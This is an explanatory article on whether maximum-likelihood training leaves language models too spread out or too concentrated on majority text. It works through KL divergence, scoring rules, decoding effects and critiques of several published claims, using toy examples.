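# Does maximum-likelihood training make language models too spread out or too typical?

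## What maximum-likelihood training rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters to make the probability of a large corpus of human writing as high as they can. This is called maximum-likelihood training, and it produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through post-training (instruction tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning), which changes the model's probabilities again.

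No base model matches human writing exactly, and researchers disagree about how the two differ. On one account, maximum-likelihood training leaves too much probability on rare or nonsensical text. On another, base models overproduce the most common wording, content and opinions in their corpus. A third account attributes both problems to a single error, and all three start from the same training objective.

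### From tokens to whole texts

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

$$Q(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} Q(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

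Suppose a corpus contains only three distinct sentences. "The cat sat" makes up 80% of it, "the cat slept" 19%, and "cat the sat", a typing error, 1%. A model that matches this corpus gives "the" a probability of 0.99 as the first token, then "cat" a probability of 1, then "sat" a probability of about 0.81. The product is 0.80, the sentence's share of the corpus. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that the next-token probabilities determine the probabilities of all texts, and vice versa.

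### Log loss and forward KL

The quantity that training lowers is the log loss, also called cross-entropy: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to real text. The logarithm turns the product above into a sum, so each token contributes its own term. Write P for the data distribution, the source from which one imagines the corpus to be a sample, and Q for the model. Then

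$$\text{log loss} = -\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one distribution lies from another. In the order KL(data, model) it bears the name forward KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = \underbrace{-\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x)}_{\text{log loss}}-\underbrace{\Big(-\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)\Big)}_{\text{entropy of the data}}$$

Log loss is therefore forward KL plus the entropy of the data, an identity that *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states as a proposition for language models. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains entropy as the average number of bits that the best possible code needs for the data, and KL as the average number of extra bits that a code built from the model needs. The toy corpus has an entropy of 0.78 bits per sentence. Training doesn't change this entropy, so a training step that lowers log loss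 lowers forward KL by the same amount.

Nobody knows the entropy of real language. Researchers fitted a scaling formula to more than 400 models (the "Chinchilla" fit) to estimate the part of the loss that no amount of data or parameters would remove. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this estimate as about 1.69 and interprets it as the entropy of natural text. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) bounds the entropy more directly. Because KL is never negative, the lowest log loss among a set of models is an upper bound on the entropy, and in that paper's setting the bound was about 0.71 bits per byte of text. Both figures are rough. A model's log loss on real text therefore does not show how much of the loss is error. It also does not show whether the error comes from too much probability on nonsense or too little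 on unusual sentences.

### Why the objective alone favors neither error

Two terms name the errors in dispute. Overdispersion means giving more probability than the data distribution does to rare or impossible text. Mode collapse means concentrating probability on a few outputs more than the data distribution does. (Model collapse is something else: the decay that sets in when developers train models on text that earlier models generated.)

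Log loss rewards neither too much spread nor too much typicality, because it is a strictly proper scoring rule. The term comes from the study of weather forecasts and other probabilistic predictions. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster can do no better on average than to report the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose instead that a model's score were the probability it had given to the sentence that occurred, which is not a proper rule. On the toy corpus, a model that reported the true distribution would average 0.68, but a model that put all its probability on "the cat sat" would average 0.80, so training on this score would produce mode collapse. Under log loss, the second model has an infinite loss because it gives zero probability to "the cat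 slept", which does occur.

Log loss is strictly proper, so the expected loss has a single minimizer, the data distribution itself. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) makes this point for language models and explains why the field settled on log loss. Log loss is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability of the text that occurred. Most other strictly proper rules require a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible for whole documents, and every proper local rule is a version of the logarithm, by a classical theorem.

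With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, perfect training on the toy corpus gives the more common sentence a probability of 80%, the less common one 19% and the typing error 1%, the same as their shares of the corpus.

### When the fit is imperfect

Real training falls short of that ideal in several ways. The model family may not contain the data distribution. A model scores each candidate token by comparing one vector that summarizes the context with one vector for the token. These vectors have a few thousand dimensions, but the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so there are many patterns of next-token probabilities that the model cannot produce. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, treat this "softmax bottleneck" as a known source of model error. The softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities,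 also cannot give any token zero probability, however absurd the token would be in context, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) mentions.

The amount of training data also limits what a model can learn. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, argue that a given quantity of text lets a model use context only up to a certain length, because the statistical influence of more distant words is too weak to distinguish from sampling noise. The loss then cannot fall below the entropy of the next token given that shorter context. They trained transformers from scratch on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles, and the loss fell with added data at close to the rate their theory predicts. By their fitted exponents, doubling the usable context removes about 20% of the remaining excess entropy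 in the stories and about 17% in the Wikipedia text. The models were small, but the mechanism still illustrates one kind of misfit, in which a model with too little data predicts as if part of the preceding text were missing.

As the corpus grows, and under some regularity conditions, the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches the member of the model family with the smallest forward KL from the data, called the KL projection. Cotterell (2026) gives this standard result in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*. The KL projection equals the data distribution only if the family contains that distribution. Cotterell adds that the theorem concerns the best model anyone could find, and that gradient descent, the procedure developers use, is not guaranteed to find it.

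Indirect evidence suggests that the shortfall matters in practice. Shao and colleagues replaced log loss with two other strictly proper rules, applied token by token to avoid the intractable sum, and reported substantial improvements in translation and summarization. Since all these rules have the same optimum, changing the rule would have made no difference if training had reached it.

### Measuring a miss in either direction

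Whether the projection is too broad or too narrow depends partly on which errors add little to forward KL, and a comparison with two alternatives makes this easier to see. Reverse KL swaps the arguments, to KL(model, data). It averages over the model's samples and becomes large when the model produces text that the data lack. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well anyone could tell samples apart. At a distance of 0.18, a judge who sees one sentence, equally likely to come from the data or the model, can guess its source correctly at most 59% of the time.

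The table applies all of them to the toy corpus and three imperfect models, with log loss and KL in bits.

| | "the cat sat" | "the cat slept" | "cat the sat" | Log loss | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread model | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 1.02 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Narrow model | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.35 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
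| Mildly narrow model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Total variation is the same for the spread model and the narrow model, but forward KL is much lower for the spread one. The narrow model cuts the probability of "the cat slept" from 19% to 1%, and that term alone adds 0.81 bits to its forward KL. The spread model raises the probability of the typing error from 1% to 19%, which increases its forward KL only by taking probability away from the two good sentences. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow model.

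This is why the literature describes forward KL as mass-covering (an imperfect solution covers all of the data but also some non-data) and reverse KL as mode-seeking (an imperfect solution fits part of the data well and drops the rest). *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Li and Malik, 2018) describes the contrast for models with too little capacity. Forward KL gives a broad model that spreads across the clusters in the data and the space between them, while reverse KL gives a narrow model that covers only a few clusters. The paper also points out an obstacle to training on reverse KL. Developers have a finite corpus, not the data distribution, and the corpus alone gives zero probability to any sentence it doesn't contain, so a model that could write anything new would have an infinite reverse KL.

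Whether a model is labeled narrow or spread does not determine its forward KL. The mildly narrow model is clearly, if moderately, concentrated, since it overstates the probability of the most common sentence and halves that of the less common one. Yet its forward KL is the lowest of the three. It is also lower than that of a spread model at the same total variation distance, with probabilities of 0.72, 0.17 and 0.11, which has a forward KL of 0.12. Forward KL rises slowly as a model leans toward the common case, but steeply when the model nearly eliminates something that occurs in the data. The formula therefore does not determine which error a trained language model will show. That depends on which imperfect models the architecture, the data and the optimizer make available.

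### Too spread out compared with what?

A model can be too spread out relative to the data, as the spread model is, or only relative to text that readers judge good. Real corpora contain typing errors, spam, broken formatting and dull or false prose, and a model that reproduced such a corpus perfectly would generate all of these at their natural rates. In the toy case, it would write "cat the sat" one time in a hundred. Readers would object, but the model would not be too spread out relative to the data. Aboulalaâ writes that high probability means "typical, not correct", and that an ungrammatical string has a small but nonzero probability in the data.

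A model can also please readers more while matching the data less, as it would if it never wrote the typing error. Human ratings alone therefore cannot show that a model is overdispersed relative to its corpus. Typicality also depends on the corpus used as the reference. As Cotterell observes, a model of *Wall Street Journal* prose and a model of Reddit converge to different distributions.

### The model and the decoder

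A trained model supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure, the decoder, uses them to produce text. Sampling at temperature 1 draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, so the output is a sample from the model's own distribution. A lower temperature shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling, under the name "nucleus sampling". It keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from that set. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step, which approximates a search for the most probable text overall.

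These choices can create or hide either error. If a model has learned the toy corpus perfectly, top-p sampling with p at 0.95 removes "cat" as a first token, so the typing error disappears from the output. Lowering p to 0.80 also removes "slept", so every sample reads "the cat sat" even though the model's own distribution has not collapsed. Greedy decoding gives the same result.

The gap between the most probable output and an ordinary sample becomes very large in longer texts. Aboulalaâ compares it to tossing a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts, while ordinary sequences contain about ten tails. Human writing likewise regularly includes mildly unlikely words, and searching for the most probable text removes them.

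Holtzman and colleagues showed both extremes with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 base model that is very small by current standards. They gave it the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and generated text from the same probabilities in two ways. Beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, while sampling from the full distribution produced a rambling passage about "Bolivian Cavalleros" and what they eat for lunch. We can learn little from the repetition about how widely training had spread the model's probability, because beam search discards nearly all of that spread. The rambling passage is a true sample of what training produced, but calling it incoherent is a reader's judgment, which doesn't measure how far the model's distribution was from that of its corpus.

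## The view that training spreads probability too widely

The case for overdispersion starts from the claim that language models are too simple to match the data exactly. Because forward KL penalizes leaving out real text more heavily than adding nonsense, the fit with the lowest forward KL should be one that adds nonsense.

### One Gaussian for two clusters

Statisticians worked out this reasoning for a different purpose. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, studied methods that replace a complicated probability distribution with a simpler one, and traced the differences between the methods to the direction of KL they minimize. He calls forward KL "inclusive" and reverse KL "exclusive". The misfit is deliberate here, since the goal is to work with a simpler distribution.

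The usual illustration fits a single Gaussian, or bell curve, to data that form two clusters. Suppose 80% of the data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 20% from a Gaussian with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function of x, so its average over the data depends only on their mean and variance. Minimizing forward KL therefore gives the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the data:

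$$\mu = 0.8\cdot 0+0.2\cdot 6=1.2,\qquad \sigma^2 = 1+0.8\cdot 0.2\cdot 6^2=6.76,\qquad \sigma=2.6$$

At x = 3, midway between the clusters, this fit has a density of about 0.12, but the density of the data is 0.0044. The fit puts 24% of its probability between 2 and 4, where only 2.3% of the data lie. This leaves less probability for the clusters themselves, so the fit is too low at the center of both.

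Minimizing reverse KL instead gives a Gaussian that is very close to the larger cluster and does not cover the smaller one. The table compares the two solutions in bits.

| Fitted Gaussian | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 1.2, standard deviation 2.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

The broad fit has a much lower forward KL, even though about a quarter of its samples fall in a region with almost no data.

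### From images to text

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, used a picture of this kind to warn researchers building image generators. They fitted one Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians under three objectives. The KL fit gave no data point an extremely low probability, but it put a lot of probability where there were no data. The Gaussians fitted under the other two objectives each matched one cluster well and missed the rest. One of these objectives was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of two KL divergences, one from the data distribution and one from the model distribution to an equal mixture of both. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a classifier that tries to detect its output, approximately minimize this divergence. Theis and colleagues concluded that a model trained by likelihood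 is more likely to produce atypical samples. They added that most such objectives lead to the same result when the model family contains the data distribution and there are plenty of data.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, applied the argument to text. The models of the time were recurrent neural networks, which, like transformers, generate one symbol after another. During training, the context is always real text. When generating, the network sometimes draws an unlikely symbol and must continue from a context unlike any in training, and it often then produces a seemingly random string. Huszár attributed this failure to the maximum-likelihood objective, whereas other researchers had attributed it to the mismatch between training and generation.

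Huszár assumed that a reader finds a text less convincing the more surprising it is, and that the reader's expectations match the data distribution P. The ideal generator would then minimize the average of −log P(x) over its own samples. A generator with only this goal would repeat the single most probable text, so he added a term that rewards entropy, which gives reverse KL. He concluded that maximum likelihood is the wrong objective for anyone who wants realistic samples, because it produces models that "overgeneralise". He acknowledged that the two directions of KL differ only in the errors they produce when the model fits badly. His demonstration used another single Gaussian, fitted to two-dimensional data, and he ran no experiment on text.

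By 2019 the argument had become a premise for new training methods. In *Triple-to-Text*, Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to turn database entries into sentences. They called the weakness of maximum likelihood intrinsic and said that changing the network's structure would generally not fix it. Yet their explanation depends on the network's limited capacity, which a different network could change. They approximated training on reverse KL, using a second network to approximate the data distribution, and reported better sentences on three datasets. They also said that users of such a system care more about quality than diversity. Their gains therefore do not establish that the original model was more spread out than the data.

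### The pull of a surprising example

A second argument concerns the individual steps of training. Each step adjusts the parameters θ along the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. For an example x, the gradient of the log loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\big(-\log Q(x)\big) = -\frac{\nabla_\theta Q(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Dividing by Q(x) gives an example with a probability of 0.001 a weight of 1,000, and one with a probability of 0.5 a weight of 2. Surprising examples therefore get the most weight, and many of them are typing errors, spam or other noise. *EMO* (Ren, Wu and Zhu, 2023) describes log loss as "recall-prioritized" for this reason. Each step raises the probability of the token that occurred, and the formula has no explicit term for low-quality tokens.

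A second formula in the same paper qualifies this. The gradient with respect to the scores that enter the softmax is Q(v) − 1 for the token that occurred and Q(v) for every other token v. The large weight disappears because an unlikely token's probability responds only weakly to its score, which cancels the division by that probability. If the token that occurred had a probability of 0.001, the gradient for its score has a magnitude of 0.999, about twice as large as for a token with a probability of 0.5 and about a hundred times as large as for one with a probability of 0.99. Training does also lower the other tokens' scores, each in proportion to the token's current probability.

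These pulls balance when the model's probability for a token matches how often the token occurs. In the toy corpus, "cat" is the first token 1% of the time, because of the typing error. When the model gives it a probability of 0.01, the rare pull upward (0.01 × 0.99) equals the frequent push downward (0.99 × 0.01). The extra weight on surprising examples therefore doesn't bias the final result if the model can adjust each score freely, but it could matter before training has finished. If a token never occurs in some context and the model gives it a probability of 0.0001 there, the downward push is only 0.0001, so the last of the misplaced probability disappears slowly.

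The softmax cannot produce an exact zero, but how much this matters depends on the scores. Suppose a vocabulary contains one good token and 50,000 absurd ones. If the absurd tokens all score 10 units below the good one, they take 69% of the probability between them, while at 20 units below they take about 0.01%. Nothing in the softmax prevents the larger difference. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, so that a 500-token text almost certainly contains at least one. That 3% adds about 0.04 bits per token to the log loss, so better training would reduce it, though the loss would fall only slightly.

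### Does covering the data mean filling the gaps?

Aboulalaâ makes a strong form of the mass-covering argument about language models, and refers readers to Minka and a textbook by Bishop for the underlying contrast. A model must give some probability to every text in its training corpus, or its loss becomes infinite. According to Aboulalaâ, this forces the model to "fill in the gaps" between those texts by giving probability to text outside the corpus.

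Covering every training document does not by itself require a model to fill the gaps between them. A lookup table could store a corpus of a million different documents and give each a probability of one in a million. Its forward KL from the corpus would be zero, and it would give no probability to any other text. A softmax model can come arbitrarily close to this table by making the probability of all other text small enough. Theis and colleagues discuss a similar table for images, whose samples would look convincing although its likelihood on new images would be poor.

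Something must therefore stop the model from memorizing. It may have too few parameters to store each document separately. Even in a large model, the parameters are shared, so a step that raises the probability of one document also changes the predictions for others with similar contexts. Early stopping could also prevent memorization, because a model that sees each document only once or twice may never fit it exactly. Aboulalaâ's explanation relies on shared parameters, as it contrasts a transformer with a lookup table. The transformer fills the gaps because of how it generalizes, and forward KL only penalizes omitting training documents.

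Most good sentences appear in no corpus, and a model of the language should give them some probability. Li and Malik, replying to Huszár, objected to reverse KL because it forbids anything absent from the corpus. A model is overdispersed only where it gives text more probability than the data distribution does. In the Gaussian example, the two clusters are the true distribution, so any extra probability between them is an error. For a language model, someone has to examine the text that fills the gaps to tell whether the probability it receives is an error.

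### From one Gaussian to a transformer

A Gaussian has a single peak, so one broad enough to cover two clusters must also put probability between them. A mixture of two Gaussians would match the same data exactly, whichever direction of KL divergence is minimized. A transformer is much closer to the mixture, since at each step it can give 80% to one token, 20% to another and almost nothing to the rest, and no token lies "between" the two.

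A language model can still fail to tell contexts apart. Suppose "olive" is always followed by "oil" in cooking articles, which contain 80% of its occurrences, and by "branch" in political commentary, which contains the other 20%. A model that could not distinguish the two contexts would have to make the same prediction in both, and the prediction with the lowest forward KL is the weighted average, 80% "oil" and 20% "branch". In a cooking article, "branch" would then get a probability of 20%, although it never follows "olive" there in the data. This is the discrete counterpart of the broad Gaussian, except that the misplaced probability goes to a word that fits a neighboring context, and none goes to scrambled strings. In political commentary, "oil" would get 80% because it is more common overall, so the same failure can make a model both too spread out and too typical. Hewitt and colleagues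 develop a related account, in which a trained model is a smoothed version of the true distribution.

A larger model trained on more data can distinguish more contexts, so it does less of this averaging and should be less overdispersed. Some overdispersion should remain, because there are always contexts too rare to learn from, the softmax bottleneck limits which predictions a model can make, and pretraining usually stops after about one pass through the corpus. In the contexts it still averages over, a model that spreads probability across several continuations has a lower expected loss than one that wrongly rules one out. How much probability is misplaced as a result has to be measured, since it can't be derived from the Gaussian example.

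### Coverage is not precision

A recent theorem supports half of the mass-covering argument. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask how often a model seriously underrates real text. They define the coverage profile as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{x\sim P}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\ge N\right]$$

This is the share of real text whose true probability is at least N times the model's, so low values are good. The measure matters for best-of-N sampling, where a user draws N answers and keeps the one that a checker rates highest. The method fails if the model gives good answers too little probability to turn up in N draws.

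Chen and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood training can achieve good coverage even when the log loss is very poor. For example, if an event occurs in one text out of a thousand, a training set of 500 texts has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. The maximum-likelihood estimate of its probability is then zero, which makes the forward KL infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1% of the data. In the general proof, each training example that a model underrates by a factor of N lowers the model's log likelihood, relative to the true distribution, by log N, so a model that underrates many examples cannot have the highest likelihood. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL grew in proportion to sequence length, while coverage at the end of training did not depend on length.

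The main theorem assumes that the model family contains the data distribution and that training finds the best member of the family. If the family doesn't contain the data distribution, the guarantee can weaken by an amount that depends on how far the family is from that distribution. On the second assumption, Chen and colleagues show that a single pass of plain gradient descent can give poor coverage on long sequences, and that rescaling the gradients corrects this in the simplified models they analyze.

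Even a model with perfect coverage can have poor precision, meaning that its own output doesn't resemble the data. In the toy corpus, the narrow model gives "the cat slept" a probability 19 times too low, so its value of Cov at N = 10 is 19%. The spread model's value at the same N is 0, even though 19% of its output consists of the typing error. Theis and colleagues give a more extreme example, which they credit to earlier work, of a model that mixes 1% of an excellent model with 99% white noise. The mixture gives every sample at least 1/100 of the probability that the excellent model gives it, so its log loss is higher by at most log 100, or 6.6 bits, per sample. Nearly all its output is noise, yet for a 1,000-token document the difference in log loss is less than 0.007 bits per token.

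This mixture is a constructed example, and nobody has argued that training produces it. Theis and colleagues show that when such a model is given part of a real image to complete, the excellent component becomes overwhelmingly more probable than the noise. By the same reasoning, a language model of this kind would generate poor text without a prompt but continue a real paragraph normally, so it would work well in ordinary use. Tests of overdispersion may therefore give different results with and without a prompt.

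*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposes measuring sample quality and coverage separately, as precision and recall. Its experiments support the common belief that variational autoencoders, which train on an approximation to likelihood, produce lower-quality images than GANs but are less prone to mode collapse. This agrees with the mass-covering account, but variational autoencoders and GANs differ in many ways besides their training objective.

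Li and Malik regard the asymmetry as an advantage. If an objective allows a model to drop part of the data, its samples can improve simply because it no longer covers the difficult cases. When the objective prevents this, better samples indicate a better model. Their defense is compatible with overdispersion, since they accept imprecise samples in exchange for full coverage.

### Early evidence from machine translation

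In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) tested translation models for this kind of spread. The models translated English into French and German and were trained with log loss on up to 35.5 million sentence pairs. For each sentence in an English–French set, the researchers sampled 10,000 translations from the model. On average, the distinct translations in a sample together accounted for only 24.9% of the model's probability. A beam search that kept 200 candidates found translations that accounted for 22.4%.

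Most sentences have many valid translations, so a wide spread is not in itself an error. Ott and colleagues therefore compared the models with the data in several ways and collected ten human translations for each of 500 sentences. They found that the models were well calibrated on single tokens, meaning that tokens with a given predicted probability occurred about that often. Over whole sentences, however, the models generally spread probability too widely, which can happen when errors too small to notice in single tokens add up. The models therefore gave individual translations too little probability, and random samples were poor.

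Some of the bad output came instead from faulty training data. In between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs, the "translation" largely copied the source sentence. The English–French model began a copy at about the rate at which copies occurred in its training data, so it did not spread probability too widely at that step. After about three copied tokens, it was almost certain to continue copying. Beam search increased the share of copies in the output, from 2.6% with one candidate to 3.5% with twenty.

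These were convolutional networks from 2018 with a narrow task, so the result is mainly of historical interest for today's base models. Ten references per sentence are also a small sample of what human translators might write. Artificial languages avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the true probability of every string, and LeBrun and colleagues used them to measure which strings a model gives too much probability.

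## The view that base models drift toward majority text

The opposing view is that a model trained on human writing drifts toward the most common wording, content and opinions in that writing. Its supporters worry less about scrambled sentences than about the minority groups, dialects and unusual ways of reasoning that a model might leave out. They make four claims: that log loss itself favors the likelier answer, that corpora contain too much majority text to begin with, that stable training removes variety, and that a model writes as the most common kind of author when the prompt doesn't identify one. The claims lead to different predictions about a base model, so each needs its own test.

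### Does log loss reward the likelier answer?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, object to using language models in place of survey participants. One objection is "flattening", in which a model's answers leave out differences within a group, such as those between Black women and white women. They attribute this to likelihood losses such as log loss, which they say "reward models for producing the more likely text outputs" and so discourage a wide range of acceptable answers. They expect newer models to have the same problem as long as developers maximize the likelihood of online text, and they make no claim about other kinds of training.

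A choice between two answers is enough to test this. Suppose that 70% of authors give one answer to a question and 30% give the other. If a model gives the common answer a probability of q, its expected log loss is

$$L(q)=-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The table gives this loss in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Model's probability for the common answer | Expected log loss |
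|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.632 |
| 70% | 0.611 |
| 80% | 0.639 |
| 90% | 0.765 |
| 99% | 1.389 |

The model that matches the authors has the lowest loss. The nearly collapsed model has more than twice that loss, and does worse than a model that gives the two answers equal probability. The claim is therefore false as a statement about what log loss rewards.

Maximum-likelihood training moves the probability of an answer toward its share of the training examples. If the common answer occurs in 70% of them, those examples raise its probability and the other 30% lower it. As with the typing error in the toy corpus, the two effects balance only when the model's probability is 70%, so training moves a model at 99% back down. Someone who considers only the examples that raise the probability might expect it to keep rising.

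The same arithmetic applies to differences within a group. Suppose the 30% who give the less common answer form a subgroup, and the context shows who belongs to it. A model that learns the difference can predict both answers with certainty, which lowers its loss from 0.611 nats to 0. Log loss thus favors learning about subgroups, at least large ones. If the subgroup wrote only one text in a thousand, learning about it would lower the average loss by less than 0.008 nats, and a model with limited data or capacity might never learn it. A pull toward frequent outputs is more plausible in rare contexts like this, which the model may fail to fit.

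Small errors in either direction raise the loss only slightly here, as mild narrowness did in the model of the toy corpus. A model at 80% has a loss only 0.028 nats above the minimum, and a model at 60% only 0.022, so training could easily leave a slight bias toward the majority or against it.

### When the decoder favors the majority

Wang and colleagues' argument works better if it is about the text that users see. A decoder with temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this squares the probabilities, so the common answer's share becomes

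$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}=\frac{0.49}{0.58}\approx 0.84$$

Greedy decoding raises it to 100%, although the model itself has learned the right proportions.

The effect of lowering the temperature grows with the number of choices in a text. Suppose a passage involves ten independent choices, each with a common option at 70%. At temperature 1, only 2.8% of sampled passages have the common option in all ten places. At temperature 0.5 this rises to about 18.5%, and under greedy decoding it is 100%. Users could therefore see a strong drift toward majority text even when the model's own distribution has no such drift.

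This doesn't explain Wang and colleagues' own human studies, in which they sampled at temperature 1 or higher. But they used post-trained chat models, and they suggest that alignment probably made the GPT models' answers especially flat.

### Reproducing a majority and amplifying it

A model can also favor the majority because its corpus does. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that training data often over-represent dominant languages, cultures and ideologies, so a model that learns the statistical patterns of such data will reflect "a narrow and skewed slice of human experience". They add that the skew is toward the norms of English-speaking, wealthier populations in the Global North.

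This argument doesn't require any error in training. If people are evenly divided between two opinions, but those who hold the first write 70% of the text on the subject, a perfect model of that text gives the first opinion 70% of the time. Its output matches the corpus but overstates how many people hold that opinion. The model is reproducing the corpus's majority, and would be amplifying it only if it gave the first opinion more than 70% of the time. If it did so 84% of the time, 20 points of the 34-point gap from an even split would come from the corpus, and 14 would come from the model or the decoder.

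Sourati and colleagues make both claims. The 2025 version of their paper says the limitation is inherent in the modeling objective, because next-token prediction favors high-probability continuations and smooths over outliers. The 70/30 example contradicts this claim about log loss. The version in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (2026), instead says more cautiously that training amplifies the bias by favoring patterns that are frequent and easy to generalize. That is more plausible, since a model with finite data does learn frequent patterns best. But the passage relies on citations to other work and doesn't compare a base model's output with its corpus.

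*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that gaps and biases in the data come first, but that generative models would lose diversity even if the data represented the world perfectly. It attributes the main homogenization to models amplifying the dominant patterns in their training data, with post-training adding a second layer. It attributes this amplification to mode collapse and notes that the term comes from research on GANs. GANs are weak evidence about maximum-likelihood training, because their objective penalizes a generator for dropping part of the data much less than forward KL does.

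Rios-Sialer's own experiment used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model, to write love stories about a nurse. When the prompt left the nurse's gender open, the model usually wrote about a woman in a heterosexual relationship. When the story began with a male nurse, same-sex relationships became more common. These results show what the model associates with nurses. To show that it amplifies a bias, we would also need to know how often nurses in comparable stories are women. If 90% of them were, a model that wrote about a female nurse 90% of the time would reproduce the stories' bias without adding to it.

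The distinction between reproduction and amplification also affects the remedy. Grimmett, writing for the University of Southern California, reports that researchers at the university want developers to put more real-world diversity into training sets. This directly addresses reproduction, because a faithful model of a more balanced corpus is more balanced, but it only partly remedies amplification. If developers raised the minority opinion's share of the corpus from 30% to 40%, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would still reduce that share to 31% in the output.

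Sourati and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, in which people adopt the phrasing of language models and later models train on what those people write. A 70% majority would stay at 70% on average if each model only reproduced the proportions in its training data, but it would grow each round if models amplified it. For example, if each new model learned only from the previous model's output, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, the majority's share would go from 70% to 84% and then to 97%.

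### The claim that stable training causes collapse

Meng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *Stability as a Liability* that pretraining itself concentrates a model's output. They call training stable if the parameters stay within bounds, the gradients shrink toward zero and the loss is smooth. They show that such training approaches a point where the gradient of the loss, including a penalty on large parameters, is zero. They then argue that this point nearly minimizes forward KL from the training set. In their final theorem, they conclude that the model puts almost all its probability on a set of K texts, where K is the number of distinct texts in the training set, a tiny fraction of all possible texts. They call this "strict mode collapse".

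The set of K texts, however, is the entire training set, so a model can collapse by Meng and colleagues' definition without losing variety or favoring common text. The four words in the earlier toy corpus can form 64 three-word strings, of which the corpus contains three. A perfect model gives all its probability to those three, at 80%, 19% and 1%. It meets the definition of collapse, yet it keeps all the corpus's variety and gives the most common sentence exactly its share. The theorem describes a model that has memorized its training set, and it assumes that the model can match that set exactly.

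Meng and colleagues also make the stronger claim that forward KL lets a model concentrate on only some of the training texts without additional penalty. This is incorrect, because forward KL penalizes leaving out real text more heavily than any other error. The theorem neither depends on this claim nor proves it.

The proof also has a gap where it goes from a small gradient to a nearly minimal KL. This step assumes that KL is a convex function of the parameters, which is generally not true for neural networks. It also uses the gradient to put an upper bound on the remaining error, but for smooth convex functions the gradient gives only a lower bound, and an upper bound requires a stronger assumption. Even if these problems were fixed, the claim about diversity would not follow, because a model with a forward KL of zero would have the same entropy as its training data.

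Meng and colleagues used an added feedback system to control the size and scope of updates during training, so their experiments don't test ordinary pretraining. They trained GPT-2 models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and a model with the BERT architecture, varied the strength of the feedback, α, and measured the proportion of high-frequency words in the output.

| Feedback strength α | High-frequency words in the output, across six runs |
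|---|---|
| 0 | 21.9% to 27.5% |
| 0.05 | 56.1% to 68.3% |
| 0.2 | 100% |

The output collapsed completely at the highest setting, which the paper attributes to maximum-likelihood training. But the runs without feedback, which are closest to ordinary training, showed no such collapse. The appendix suggests that the feedback system may have caused it. The system's reward includes a factor that falls as the model's entropy on a batch of text rises, so it favors text on which the model is already confident.

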